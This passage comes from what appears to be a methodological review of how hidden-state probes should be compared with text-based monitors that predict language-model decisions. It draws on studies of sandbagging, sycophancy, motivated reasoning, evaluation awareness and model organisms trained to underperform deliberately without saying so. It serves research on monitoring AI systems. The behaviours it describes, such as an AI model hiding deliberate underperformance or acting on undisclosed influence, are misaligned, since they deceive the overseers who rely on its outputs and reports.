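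The later probe and the monitor both had the text up to the end of the reasoning, and the probe did better for all three models, though by a smaller margin for Llama. Mirtaheri and Belkin conclude that hidden states reveal motivated reasoning more reliably than the written reasoning does. But the table shows that the probe had labels and the monitor had none, which could also explain the gap. For two of the three kinds of hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin also dropped runs whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert", which are the runs a text monitor would find easiest. Dropping them suits a study of unacknowledged influence, but for those two kinds of hint the result applies only to runs without such words.

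The last row has to stay at "no" for every observer, because one that could rerun the question without the hint would get the label directly instead of predicting it.

Some differences in the information given to the two predictors are harmless. In the story experiment described earlier, Jung and colleagues left the instruction "Write a long story" out of the observers' text. The instruction was the same for every story, so it couldn't have helped the observers tell the stories apart. Leaving out a constant instruction matters more for an observer without training examples, which has no other way to learn how the instruction affects the model.

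### Text that reaches only the probe

Researchers can leave a system prompt out of the observer's transcript, but they can't keep it from a probe in the same way. The target model has processed the system prompt, so every later hidden state may contain information about it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that these traces are, in principle, complete. Under standard assumptions about initialisation and training, two different prompts produce different hidden states at their last tokens with probability one. They treat the distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that random weights almost surely fall outside it. They rule out the first case by constructing an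 example of weights for which the distance isn't zero, then show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the small set. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recover the prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. Their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and repeats this at each later position. Most probes read only one position, and Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient way to recover the prompt from a single position to future work. A hidden state can therefore identify the whole prompt even if a small classifier can't easily read all of it.

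A probe's accuracy also depends on its position in the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B on one benchmark, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to recover which of four options the hint had named. In runs whose reasoning never mentioned the hint, accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, close to chance (0.25) in the middle, and 0.95 at the end.

An experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how withheld text could make a probe look better than it is. When the researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten options, its later answers were spread across the ten. No secret choice existed, because every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state. When they wrote a particular secret choice into the context, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. An observer who couldn't see that line would be right about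 one time in ten. A probe might be right nearly every time, which would look like evidence of a private intention even though the probe had only recovered the line withheld from the observer.

The remedy is to give the observer the complete text, including the system prompt, tool definitions and tool results. Sometimes the practical question is about an observer who will never have that text, such as an outside auditor. Researchers can then test two observers, one with the complete text X and one with the visible part Z, and split the probe's lead:

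S(probe) − S(observer on Z) = [S(probe) − S(observer on X)] + [S(observer on X) − S(observer on Z)].

The first bracket is the probe's advantage when both predictors have the same text. The second is how much the observer's performance improves when it is given the missing text. If the second is large enough, the probe can far outperform the auditor even when the first is zero or negative.

Missing reasoning text creates the same problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes with a word-frequency classifier that read only the input. The probes were only modestly better before the reasoning but far better after it. The study concludes that the model comes to represent further information about the decision during reasoning, and that this information can't be recovered from the prompt. That may well be right, but the classifier never received the reasoning, so the gap doesn't show whether the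 reasoning text also contained the information.

### Removing the text that gives the behaviour away

Researchers can also match the text by removing the revealing parts for both predictors, as evaluators of output monitors often do. If the system prompt tells a model to give wrong answers, a monitor that quotes the instruction hasn't detected much. A probe evaluated on unfiltered text can benefit from the same instruction without anyone noticing.

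*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) measured how much probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias depend on text that reveals the behaviour. Filtering out such text, including system prompts or chain-of-thought reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained "model organisms", models built to show a chosen behaviour, whose outputs never described that behaviour.

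| Behaviour | Probe AUROC, unfiltered evaluation | Probe AUROC on model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The results are good evidence that a probe's high score can come largely from words that an observer could also read. If an evaluation removes those words only from the observer's input, they account for some of the probe's lead. The model organisms are a harder test for probes. Training put the tendency into their weights, so their hidden states could in principle reveal something that the text alone does not. The linear probe performed close to chance on sandbagging.

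A lower score doesn't prove that hidden states contain nothing beyond the text. The probe is linear, and a different layer or a more flexible classifier might do better. The model organisms also differ from the models in the unfiltered tests, so the missing words may not explain the whole drop. The probe's decline alone doesn't show how far it is ahead of the observer, because an observer that loses the same words will also get worse, and a probe at 0.58 could still be ahead of an observer at 0.50.

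Researchers can filter out revealing text in two ways. One is to run the model on the full text and drop the hidden states at the revealing tokens. Later states still contain information about those tokens, so the probe has some access to text the observer can't see. The other is to delete the text and run the model again. This removes the leftover information but can change the behaviour, since a model that is no longer told to underperform may try its best. Researchers who delete text therefore need to record the model's decisions again and relabel the cases.

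*The Illusion of Intent*, also at ICML, reports an even larger fall. When the researchers removed highly predictive words, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. They interpret this as a sign that the probes relied on surface vocabulary, which is persuasive. But an AUROC below 0.10 is far below chance, and reversing the probe's scores would raise it above 0.90, so the altered prompts still contained a strong signal in the opposite direction. Removing words can create new differences between the classes. The study's other test avoids this problem by using benign and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary.

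Formatting can reveal the label as well. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined linear probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They responded mostly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and failed to generalise across free-form prompts. If the two classes in a dataset have different layouts, filtering the words won't be enough to hide the label.

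### When only the probe has labels

A probe learns from examples of the target model's behaviour, whereas a zero-shot judge, a language model given instructions but no labelled examples, has to guess from general knowledge how that particular model behaves. Even when both receive the same text, the probe can learn, for example, how often the model follows hints and on which kinds of question.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparator can matter. It tests a probe that predicts whether a language model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe had an AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.480 for a zero-shot judge and 0.727 for a predictor fitted to the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of uncertainty. The probe's lead was 0.28 over the judge but only 0.033 over the fitted predictor, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The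 fitted predictor was trained on labels and the judge was not, but they also had different inputs, so labels may not explain the whole difference between them.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, come closer to isolating the effect of labels. They worked with versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained to follow hints at various rates. A case was positive if adding a hint made the model switch to the hinted answer. They compared a prompted language model, a language model fine-tuned on labelled cases, and a probe trained on the same kind of labels. Both text monitors read the hinted question, the model's reasoning and its answer. The probe read the hidden states at the answer tokens. These are AUROCs on datasets that the trained monitors had not seen:

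| Monitor | Labels | Maths problems (SVAMP) | Social questions (SIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | None | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned language model | Yes | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Probe | Yes | 0.91 | 0.76 |

On maths, the probe's lead falls from 0.04 to 0.02 once the text monitor has labels. On questions from the dataset used for training, the reported changes imply scores of about 0.92 for the fine-tuned monitor and 0.91 for the probe. On social questions, labels close little of the gap, and the probe still leads by 0.12.

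Ferreira and colleagues investigated why the two tasks differ. In maths, when a model follows a hint, its last calculation often contradicts its answer. This happened in 79% of positive cases and 4% of negative ones. On ECQA, the question-answering dataset used for training, the answer was absent from the reasoning in 26% of positive cases and 7% of negative ones. When the researchers created mismatches by replacing the reasoning in positive ECQA cases with reasoning from another example, the fine-tuned monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The monitor could therefore use a mismatch when the text contained one, which makes it more plausible that the probe's remaining lead reflects a shortage of evidence in the text. A stronger text monitor might still find other clues.

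The simplest way to give both predictors the same labels is to train a text classifier on the same cases as the probe, with the same training and test split. Jung and colleagues did this and also used the same fitting procedure for both. They chose text embeddings with 3,072 dimensions to narrow the size difference between the two predictors' inputs. An access table should give the number of labels each predictor received, because "yes" could mean 50 labelled cases or 5,000. If a prompted judge is the only observer of practical interest, researchers can still report it, provided they also report the trained classifier.

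### When the observer has seen the choice

An observer can also have too much information. This is easy to miss when the target is something related to the choice, such as the reason for it or the option the model rejected, rather than the choice itself.

One answer is to report results separately for each access regime. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) does this with a monitor that looks for the influence of a preference planted in a model's context. The monitor's instructions stayed the same, but it received the context with the final answer, the reasoning, or both. Adding the reasoning to the answer raised its AUROC by 0.019 when the user stated the preference openly and by 0.010 when the user only implied it. There was no detectable benefit when the preference came from a tool. A single score from a monitor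 that read everything would not have shown how little the reasoning added. A probe can be tested under the same three regimes, with hidden states taken from before or after the answer.

### The path the model did not take

In Sion's *Before the Choice*, the source of the losing probe in the first part of this report, the comparator received the model's choice as input. Each prompt described a small world through rules that link one state to the next. Two first moves, A and B, led to separate branches with rewards at their ends, and the target model, Gemma 4 31B, answered with one letter. The probe used the hidden state at the last token before the answer to predict the world state two steps along the branch the model would not choose, rather than the letter itself.

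Sion had already discarded an earlier target, the final state of the unchosen branch. In all 300 pilot worlds, this was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any path. The new target was one of six intermediate states. Worlds came in pairs, and a predictor earned credit only if it got both right, which random guessing would do about 2.8% of the time. The final test used 293 pairs, and Sion required the probe to beat four comparators.

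| Predictor | What it used | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Hidden state before the answer, and the candidate labels | 0.020 |
| Prompt average | Average of the prompt's token vectors | 0.000 |
| Probe with shuffled targets | Same inputs, wrong training labels | 0.020 |
| Elimination | Probes for four other states, then a guess between the two left | about 0.020 |
| Text and choice | Seven text features and the model's A or B | 0.195 |

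The probe beat only the prompt average. It trailed the text-and-choice comparator by 0.174 (95% interval 0.129 to 0.220). The probe that Sion had registered in advance therefore clearly failed, but the result is much weaker evidence about the hidden states, because the two predictors didn't have the same usable information.

A predictor needs the model's choice of branch in order to find a state on the unchosen one. The comparator received the model's answer, while the probe had to infer the choice from a hidden state recorded before the answer. Other linear probes recovered the choice from hidden states with 97% to 100% accuracy in the development data, so the information was present, but this probe had to both extract the choice and use it to find a state on the opposite branch.

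The probe was also handicapped because it represented each candidate state by a fixed vector for its label, taken outside the prompt. Later diagnostics showed that a probe of this kind couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly, although a text-based control recovered them easily. Sion therefore describes the result as a failure of this measurement method. A matched comparison would give the choice to both predictors or to neither, and would let both use what the prompt says about the labels.

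#### Reconstruction by elimination

Sion next represented each candidate by the model's hidden state at that candidate's label in the prompt. In exploratory tests, paired accuracy rose to about 0.69. Elimination could explain this result more simply than the probe reading information about the unchosen branch. Only two states lie two steps from the start, one on each branch, so a probe that identifies the state on the chosen branch can pick the other one.

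A control that used this elimination strategy had a paired accuracy of 0.818, compared with 0.688 for the probe. The probe may not have used elimination, but its score isn't evidence that it did anything else. More data wouldn't help, because the problem is the target. Sion stopped the planned confirmatory test and redesigned the worlds.

#### The matched worlds

In the new design, the unchosen branch splits into two chains of equal length. One leads to a reward and the other to a dead end. Sion made each world's twin by swapping two lines of rules, so that the reward and the dead end trade places. The best move, the chosen branch and the list of candidates stay the same, and only the correct answer changes.

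In the main version, the changed lines come after the tokens from which Sion takes the candidates' hidden states, so those states should be identical in the two worlds. Sion confirmed that they were bit-for-bit identical.

The design puts an upper limit on some comparators. Let the correct answer be B in one world and C in its twin, and let g be any deterministic predictor that sees only the model's choice, the candidates and their hidden states. These inputs are the same in both worlds, so g must give the same answer twice. Its accuracy over the pair is

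½(1[g = B] + 1[g = C]) ≤ ½,

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A predictor that randomises does no better on average, because its probabilities of answering B and C can't add up to more than 1. Sion calls this the invariant-comparator bound. The probe can exceed it only by using the hidden state before the answer, which comes after the changed lines.

In the first run of this test the probe's accuracy was 0.479, but it also failed a check on whether it could read states along the chosen path. Sion treated the result as inconclusive, added training worlds and used the check to select another layer. The new probe identified the first state on the chosen path among twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy, and the continuation of that path with 75.6% accuracy. On the unchosen path it reached 0.521, with a 95% interval from 0.480 to 0.557 and p = 0.18. (Sion scored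 single worlds against 0.5 here, because the chance level for pairs depends on how the two predictions are related.)

This null result is more informative than the original loss, since the probe did read related facts from the same model. It doesn't rule out a small effect. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 families of worlds would have only a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02, and chose not to run it. The order of the text also seems to matter. When the changed lines came before the candidate labels, the probe's accuracy was 0.703, against 0.517 for the strongest of three controls that Sion added afterwards. In that version, the candidates' hidden states could differ between the twins, so the bound doesn't apply.

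The bound applies only to predictors that never see the changed rules, so even a high score in the main version would not have shown an advantage over every text observer. A short program that followed the rules in the prompt would find the correct chain in every world.

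## Choosing comparators strong enough to test the claim

Even when a probe and an observer share a cut-off, a text and a set of labels, the probe may outperform the observer only because the observer is a poor predictor. In Sion's symbolic worlds, a word counter would fail where a short program succeeds, so beating the word counter would show little. Each comparator represents a simpler explanation of the probe's accuracy, and researchers have to test the plausible ones.

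The table lists nine comparators, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Comparator | Explanation that a clear win rules out |
|---|---|
| Class frequency | The probe has learned only which decision is more common |
| Length and position | The probe tracks how long the text is, or how far the run has got |
| Word counts | Individual words give the decision away |
| Text embeddings, with the same classifier as the probe | The text's general content, as that embedding represents it, is enough |
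| Fine-tuned text model | A text model that learns from the same past decisions does as well |
| Prompted language model, with no examples and then with many | A capable reader can work out the decision, or learn the model's habits from a few cases |
| Output entropy, fitted on labels | The probe reads only how uncertain the model's next output is |
| Answers to follow-up questions | The model's answers to further questions reveal as much |
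| Another model's hidden states | Any language model's processing of the text would serve |

The order reflects how much information each comparator can use, but their scores often don't follow it. A classifier trained on word counts sometimes beats a large language model given no examples, so comparators that need little compute are worth running even when a stronger one is available.

### From class frequency to word counts

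Always predicting the more common decision gives an AUROC of only 0.5, but it can give high accuracy on unbalanced data. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who published nine prediction tasks on the Alignment Forum, avoid this problem by multiplying the share of positives that a method classifies correctly by the share of negatives that it classifies correctly. A coin toss scores 0.25 and a constant guess scores 0. One task is to predict, from part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, whether the model will stop reasoning within 100 tokens. When prompted for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-5.2 predicted "yes" in at least 97% of cases, although only half were positive, so it scored close to 0.

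The longer a model has been reasoning, the more likely it is to be near the end, so a method could do well on this task by measuring length. Ivanova and colleagues therefore balanced positive and negative test cases within each band of 500 tokens. They also predict whether Gemma 3 27B will issue a command to shut itself down after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. The command tends to come late in a conversation, so they matched cases by the number of turns. Balancing removes the shortcut for every predictor, while running a length-only comparator on unbalanced data shows how much of the probe's score the shortcut could explain.

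Word-count baselines usually use TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for sycophantic responses with a TF-IDF classifier on the same responses. For Gemma 3 12B, the classifier's AUROC was 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.88 and 0.84, 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe. The paper concludes that Llama's hidden states contain some structure that the text does not reveal. The comparison does not establish this, because word counts ignore word order, and a model that reads whole sentences might close a gap of this size.

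### Text models trained on the same cases

Embeddings retain more of a text's meaning than word counts do. If the researcher feeds them to the same kind of classifier that the probe uses, the two predictors differ mainly in their input. As Jung and colleagues say of their story experiment, if the probe does better, that shows it outperforms particular embeddings and readouts, but doesn't show that the text lacks the information.

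In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) used a much weaker text model, the small "base" version of BERT, as their comparator. They predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B would solve maths problems by reasoning in writing, with 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems for each pairing of model and dataset. They seem to have fed BERT's embeddings to a small neural network, as they did with the hidden states, without fine-tuning BERT. The table gives the accuracy of predictions made before any reasoning, where chance is 50%.

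| Target model and problems | Probe | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The probe was more accurate than BERT in all six pairings, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Afzal and colleagues conclude that hidden states encode information about intermediate calculations that BERT cannot capture. But they tuned the probe for each dataset and trained a separate one for every layer, while leaving BERT at its default settings. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a lucky choice of layer could account for much of the smaller leads. BERT was also ahead at five of the eleven points measured during Mistral's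 reasoning on the algebra problems.

This probe also predicts correctness, so, like David's, it may mostly be detecting hard problems. Testing this requires a text model that can judge how hard a maths problem is, which BERT probably does badly. The results support the claim that hidden states from before reasoning starts predict correctness better than a modest text classifier does, but they are weak evidence that those states contain steps of the solution.

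Fine-tuning adjusts a text model's weights to fit the labelled cases, so the model can learn features that a fixed embedding leaves out. Ferreira and colleagues' fine-tuned monitor, for example, came within 0.02 AUROC of the probe on maths problems. With few labels, a large model can overfit, and the fixed embedding may then be the stronger comparator.

### Prompted language models

A prompted language model can follow an argument or solve the problem given to the target model, which a predictor based on word counts cannot do. But without examples, it has to guess the target model's habits. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict whether an agent in a negotiation game would accept an offer. With none of that agent's earlier games in the prompt, the AUROC was 0.486,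 slightly below chance. It rose to 0.684 with two games and 0.785 with sixteen. Testing Gemini only without examples would have badly underestimated its ability to predict the agent's decisions. A language-model agent that can search and reread the transcript may predict even better.

Across the nine tasks of Ivanova and colleagues, probes or TF-IDF beat the prompted GPT-5.2 monitors on six. They tested most methods on data from the training source and on data from elsewhere, because a method that has learned a quirk of one dataset tends to fail on another. In one task, a "Stanford professor" endorses the correct answer, and the predictor must judge from the reasoning whether the model deferred to the professor or reached the answer independently. These are scores on the measure for which chance is 0.25:

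| Method | Moral dilemmas, as in training | Everyday physical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | Moderately lower |
| TF-IDF | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe (pools all tokens) | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The monitor did best on familiar data, but the attention probe did best on unfamiliar data. Every probe predicted whether the model would stop within 100 tokens with an AUROC above 0.90 on unfamiliar data, while the monitors did worse than chance. Prompted monitors did better at judging whether a piece of reasoning was unusually long for its question, perhaps because a language model can estimate how much reasoning a question needs.

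Ivanova and colleagues looked for tasks on which reading the reasoning falls short, so the count of six out of nine doesn't estimate how often probes win in general. They dropped an easier version of the professor task, in which the hint could be wrong, after monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96. The winning methods also include TF-IDF, which is black-box, so the results are better evidence that training on labelled cases beats prompting than that hidden states beat text.

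### Controlling for output confidence

A model that is unsure of its next token is often about to make a mistake or change its answer. A probe could score well by picking up this uncertainty, which anyone with the output probabilities can calculate directly. The usual summary is the entropy of the output distribution,

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is 0 when one output has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. Fitting a small classifier on labelled cases turns the entropy into a forecast. For a choice between answers A and B, the logit margin also gives the direction:

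m = log p(A) − log p(B).

If the cut-off is the last token before the answer and the model always picks the likelier option, comparing the two options' probabilities gives the decision exactly, so no probe can predict it more accurately. At earlier cut-offs, the researcher can interrupt a copy of the run, ask for an answer and read the two probabilities at that point.

In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) estimated how much of a probe's signal reflects the model's confidence. The probe's target was the loss on each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Carmichael ranked the tokens by probe score, loss and confidence, removed from the first two rankings whatever the confidence ranking predicted, and correlated what was left. A simple relationship with confidence can't explain any correlation that remains.

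In GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's score and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 when Carmichael controlled for the highest output probability. Adding entropy as a control lowered it to 0.211. Across 14 models, controlling for the highest probability and the length of the hidden-state vector removed an average of 60.3% of the signal. The remaining signal varied considerably between models, and was still readable in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters but not in those with 3 and 8 billion.

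Loss and confidence are calculated from the same output probabilities, so they are closely related, and the average of 60% may not carry over to choices such as tool calls. The result is still a strong reason to include the control. Carmichael also found that the remainder was useful in practice. On question-answering tasks, a probe allowed to flag 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the errors that confidence monitoring had missed.

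Confidence is a strong comparator for some targets but useless for others. Ivanova and colleagues recorded answer entropy at each sentence of the reasoning in a task that asks whether a user's stated opinion swayed the model. Entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.83, competitive with their best methods, presumably because a model is easier to sway when it is unsure. But an entropy classifier scored only about 0.25, which is chance for that task, at spotting answers the model rarely gives to a question.

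### Follow-up questions

An observer that can query the target model has more to work with than one set of output probabilities. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, let the model answer a question and then asked it about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it thought its answer was correct. For follow-up question j they recorded

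z_j = P("yes" | question, answer, follow-up j),

and trained a linear classifier on these numbers, together with the model's stated confidence and, where there were fixed options, its probabilities for each. The classifier doesn't take the model's self-assessment at face value. It learns from labels which patterns of "yes" go with wrong answers.

This black-box method often matched or beat linear predictors trained on the model's hidden states, and it consistently beat them on open-ended questions. The gap was widest when Sam and colleagues trained predictors for Llama 3 70B on one question-answering dataset and tested them on another.

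| Training and test data | Hidden state | Follow-up answers |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, then Natural Questions | 0.490 | 0.896 |
| Natural Questions, then SQuAD | 0.497 | 0.793 |

The probe's AUROCs are at chance level, so it learned nothing that transferred. A classifier with about 50 inputs is less able to fit the quirks of one dataset than a classifier with thousands, which may explain part of the difference. The probe was also simple, a linear readout of the hidden state at the last token, and one with a carefully chosen layer and position might have done better. Still, a researcher who claims that hidden states predict correctness better than any black-box method has to account for the black-box classifier's results.

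Sam and colleagues predicted whether an answer was correct after the model had given it. To forecast a choice, the observer must put the follow-up questions to a copy of the run at the cut-off, before the model has chosen. The method needs dozens of extra queries per case, although they can run in parallel. If probabilities are unavailable, the observer can sample "yes" and "no" answers instead. In one test on GPT-3.5, sampling lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02.

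### Another model's hidden states

A black-box predictor may also use hidden states, as long as they come from a model other than the one being predicted. Shapira and colleagues gave a small frozen language model (1 to 2 billion parameters) the public record of a bargaining or negotiation game. They discarded the small model's prediction and fed its hidden state to a separate classifier, along with features of the game and an embedding of the dialogue. The classifier learned from games between 13 leading language models and from up to 16 games played by the agent it had to predict. The test agents were 91 programs that students had built around Gemini models.

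With 16 games from each agent, the small model's hidden states raised the AUROC for predicting whether an agent would accept or reject an offer from 0.791 to 0.831 in bargaining and from 0.803 to 0.852 in negotiation. The full system also beat the prompted Gemini model by 6.1 and 6.7 points, but it had up to 3,000 labelled decisions by other agents that the prompted model wasn't given. Hidden states helped predict the size of the next offer in bargaining but made no clear difference in negotiation, where the history of offers already predicted it well. The AUROC gains come from the best of three small models in each game. With the weakest, the gain in bargaining was 2.1 points.

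These hidden states came from a small language model that processed the game, not from the agents that made the decisions, yet they improved on the text features. A probe on the target model's own states might likewise beat text embeddings because a language model has already organised the text in a useful way. Using another model's hidden states as the comparator tests this explanation, and peer probes extend the idea.

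### Equal effort

Even a strong type of comparator can be a weak test if nobody has tuned it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses five-fold cross-validation to choose its probe's layer, regularisation strength and token position. This search is fair as long as the black-box predictor is tuned too. Four rules keep the comparison even.

1. Train every predictor that needs labels on the same cases, and keep related prompts on the same side of each split.
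2. Set one tuning budget for all. Each layer tried counts as an attempt, just like each embedding, prompt wording or set of examples tried for the observer.
3. Choose all settings on the same validation set, including the layer, the decision threshold and the observer that will serve as the main comparator.
4. Write these choices down, then score both predictors on the test set once.

The number of attempts is only a rough measure of effort. Ivanova and colleagues ran 50 automatic trials for each kind of probe and revised the monitors' prompts several times by hand. A prompt revision may take more human work than 50 trials, but it explores far fewer possibilities. They don't expect to have found the best combination of model and prompt. Thresholds also affected the comparison. On the shutdown task, probes scored clearly higher than the confidence-rating monitors at the chosen thresholds but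 had similar AUROCs, so much of the gap came from the choice of thresholds.

Breaking the third rule favours whichever side has more candidates. Suppose that m layers are equally good, with a true AUROC of s. Each measured score has a random error with standard deviation τ, and the errors of any two layers have correlation r. If the errors are roughly normal, the best-looking layer has an expected score of

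s + τ √(1 − r) a_m,

where a_m is the expected maximum of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 28 layers, a_m is about 2.0. With τ = 0.042 and r = 0.9, the best layer will appear about 0.027 better than it is. A single untuned baseline gets no such bonus, so the probe can win without being better.

The same formula applies to observers. If a researcher runs ten observers on the test data and compares the probe with the highest scorer, selection inflates that observer's score and may hide a real probe advantage. The effect is greatest when the observers are nearly tied, since one far ahead of the rest would have been chosen anyway.

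Several studies avoid using test data to choose a layer. *Why2Speak* uses nested cross-validation, which picks the layer by validating within each training portion and then scores only that layer on the held-out portion. Shapira and colleagues average the results over all layers between 60% and 90% of the model's depth. Jung and colleagues fixed the layer beforehand and then required the probe to beat both of their main text observers. This deliberately strict requirement makes a claimed win more credible but misses some small wins.

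### A worked case

*Confidence Without Cause* compares one probe with eight predictors that don't use hidden states. Each problem comes in four versions that differ only in one irrelevant detail. In one problem, the model must find the kinetic energy of an object, and the versions mention a laboratory floor of 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answers 36 joules every time, but the log-probability it gives that answer falls by 1.03 from the first version to the last. A problem counts as "sensitive" if the answer's log-probability in any version is at least 0.5 lower than in the first. Of 135 problems, 70 were sensitive.

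The probe averages the hidden states at the end of the four prompts and has an AUROC of 0.760 at layer 18.

| Comparator | AUROC | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output entropy, fitted on labels | 0.727 | One pass through the model |
| Nine features combined, including entropy | 0.705 | One pass through the model |
| Check that compares outputs for two versions | 0.668 | Two queries |
| Word counts, prompt | 0.651 | Prompt |
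| Word counts, answer and rationale | 0.646 | Generated text |
| Classifier on the written reasoning | 0.599 | Generated text |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.537 | Repeated sampling |
| Zero-shot language-model judge | 0.480 | A judge model |

If the study had compared the probe only with word counts in the prompt, it would have reported a lead of 0.11. The probe leads the reasoning classifier by 0.16 and the judge by 0.28. It leads the two-query check by 0.09, which is sizeable but slightly smaller than the gaps the study says its sample can resolve. Its lead over fitted entropy is only the 0.033 mentioned earlier, and the interval (−0.074 to 0.141) allows for a useful advantage for the probe or a modest one for entropy.

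Two features of the design inflate the probe's lead. Layer 18 was the best of 28, and the interval doesn't account for that search. The figures in the formula above roughly match this study's error, except for the correlation between layers, which is a guess. If that guess is right, the search alone could produce most of the 0.033 lead, though less if only some layers score near the top. The probe also averages four versions of each problem, while the entropy comparator needs a single pass. A probe on single versions scored 0.747, which would cut the lead to about 0.020. Taking the highest of eight comparators shrinks the lead, but probably not by much, because their scores are spread out.

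The second row shows that adding features can weaken a comparator. It combines entropy with eight other features but scores below entropy alone, probably because 135 problems are too few to fit them all well. A researcher who tested only this combined model, reasonably assuming that more features make a stronger comparator, would have reported a lead of 0.055.

The researchers also trained a second probe to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. When they used it to predict sensitivity, it scored 0.766, slightly above the probe trained for that purpose. The second probe reads hidden states, so it isn't an observer, but comparing the two tests whether the original probe mostly detects hard problems. The two probes overlap considerably, but the original still scored 0.738 after the researchers removed the part that the correctness probe explained.

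This comparison is good evidence that the probe detects more than the prompt's vocabulary, but no evidence that hidden states add information beyond output uncertainty. It also lacks a fine-tuned text model, a judge given examples, follow-up questions and another model's hidden states, any of which might have scored above 0.727.

### How strong is strong enough

A critic can always ask for another comparator. But if a probe had to beat every possible comparator, no result would ever count as evidence for the claim, because an observer with the weights can match any probe.

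The claim should determine the comparators. A researcher who claims only that a probe beats word counts needs only a well-tuned word-count predictor. To claim that the probe detects something other than uncertainty, they need a predictor fitted to entropy or the logit margin. To claim that the result depends on the target model's own hidden states, and not just any language model's, they need a probe on another model's hidden states. A critic who asks for another comparator then has to name the explanation it would test. The objection that a bigger model might do better is fair only if the claim covers bigger models.

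A claim that a probe is useful in practice should be tested against predictors that the application has the time and compute to run. *Confidence Without Cause* recommends judging a probe against the baseline that takes the least compute and could plausibly explain the probe's accuracy. Anyone who can read a model's hidden states can also get its output probabilities from the same pass, so entropy belongs in almost every comparison. Fifty follow-up questions may be practical for a loan decision but far too slow for a check on every tool call. In the second case, a probe that is less accurate than follow-up questions may still be the best monitor available, and the researcher can report the gap in accuracy along with the difference in time and compute.

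Some strong comparators will appear only after a study is finished. If a new black-box predictor beats the probe on fresh data, that result refutes the broader claim that hidden states hold information such predictors can't recover. It doesn't change the original finding that the probe beat the named comparator with the stated resources.

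## Testing whether the signal is specific to this model and this run

A probe can predict a model's choice from hidden states that encode how hard the question is, or how strongly the wording pushes towards one answer. Any capable language model that reads the same prompt can represent these things too. Shapira and colleagues found that in bargaining games, the hidden states of a model that took no part in the decisions can help predict them. A probe may therefore outperform text classifiers without using any information specific to the model that makes the decision.

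Researchers can test whether the signal is specific to this model and this run by keeping the labels and the type of classifier fixed and changing where the hidden states come from. Every predictor in the table below learns to predict the same decisions by the same target model.

| Source of the hidden states | Weights | Wording | Format and context | What a lead for the original states would suggest |
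|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model (peer probe) | Different | Same | Much the same | The target model's own weights matter, or its states are better in general |
| The target model, on a paraphrase | Same | Different | Same | The exact wording matters |
| The target model, on the same text in another format | Same | Same | Different | The exact context of the run matters |
| The target model, on the original run | Same | Same | Same | (Reference) |

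A tie with any control means that the predictor didn't need whatever that control changed.

### Peer probes

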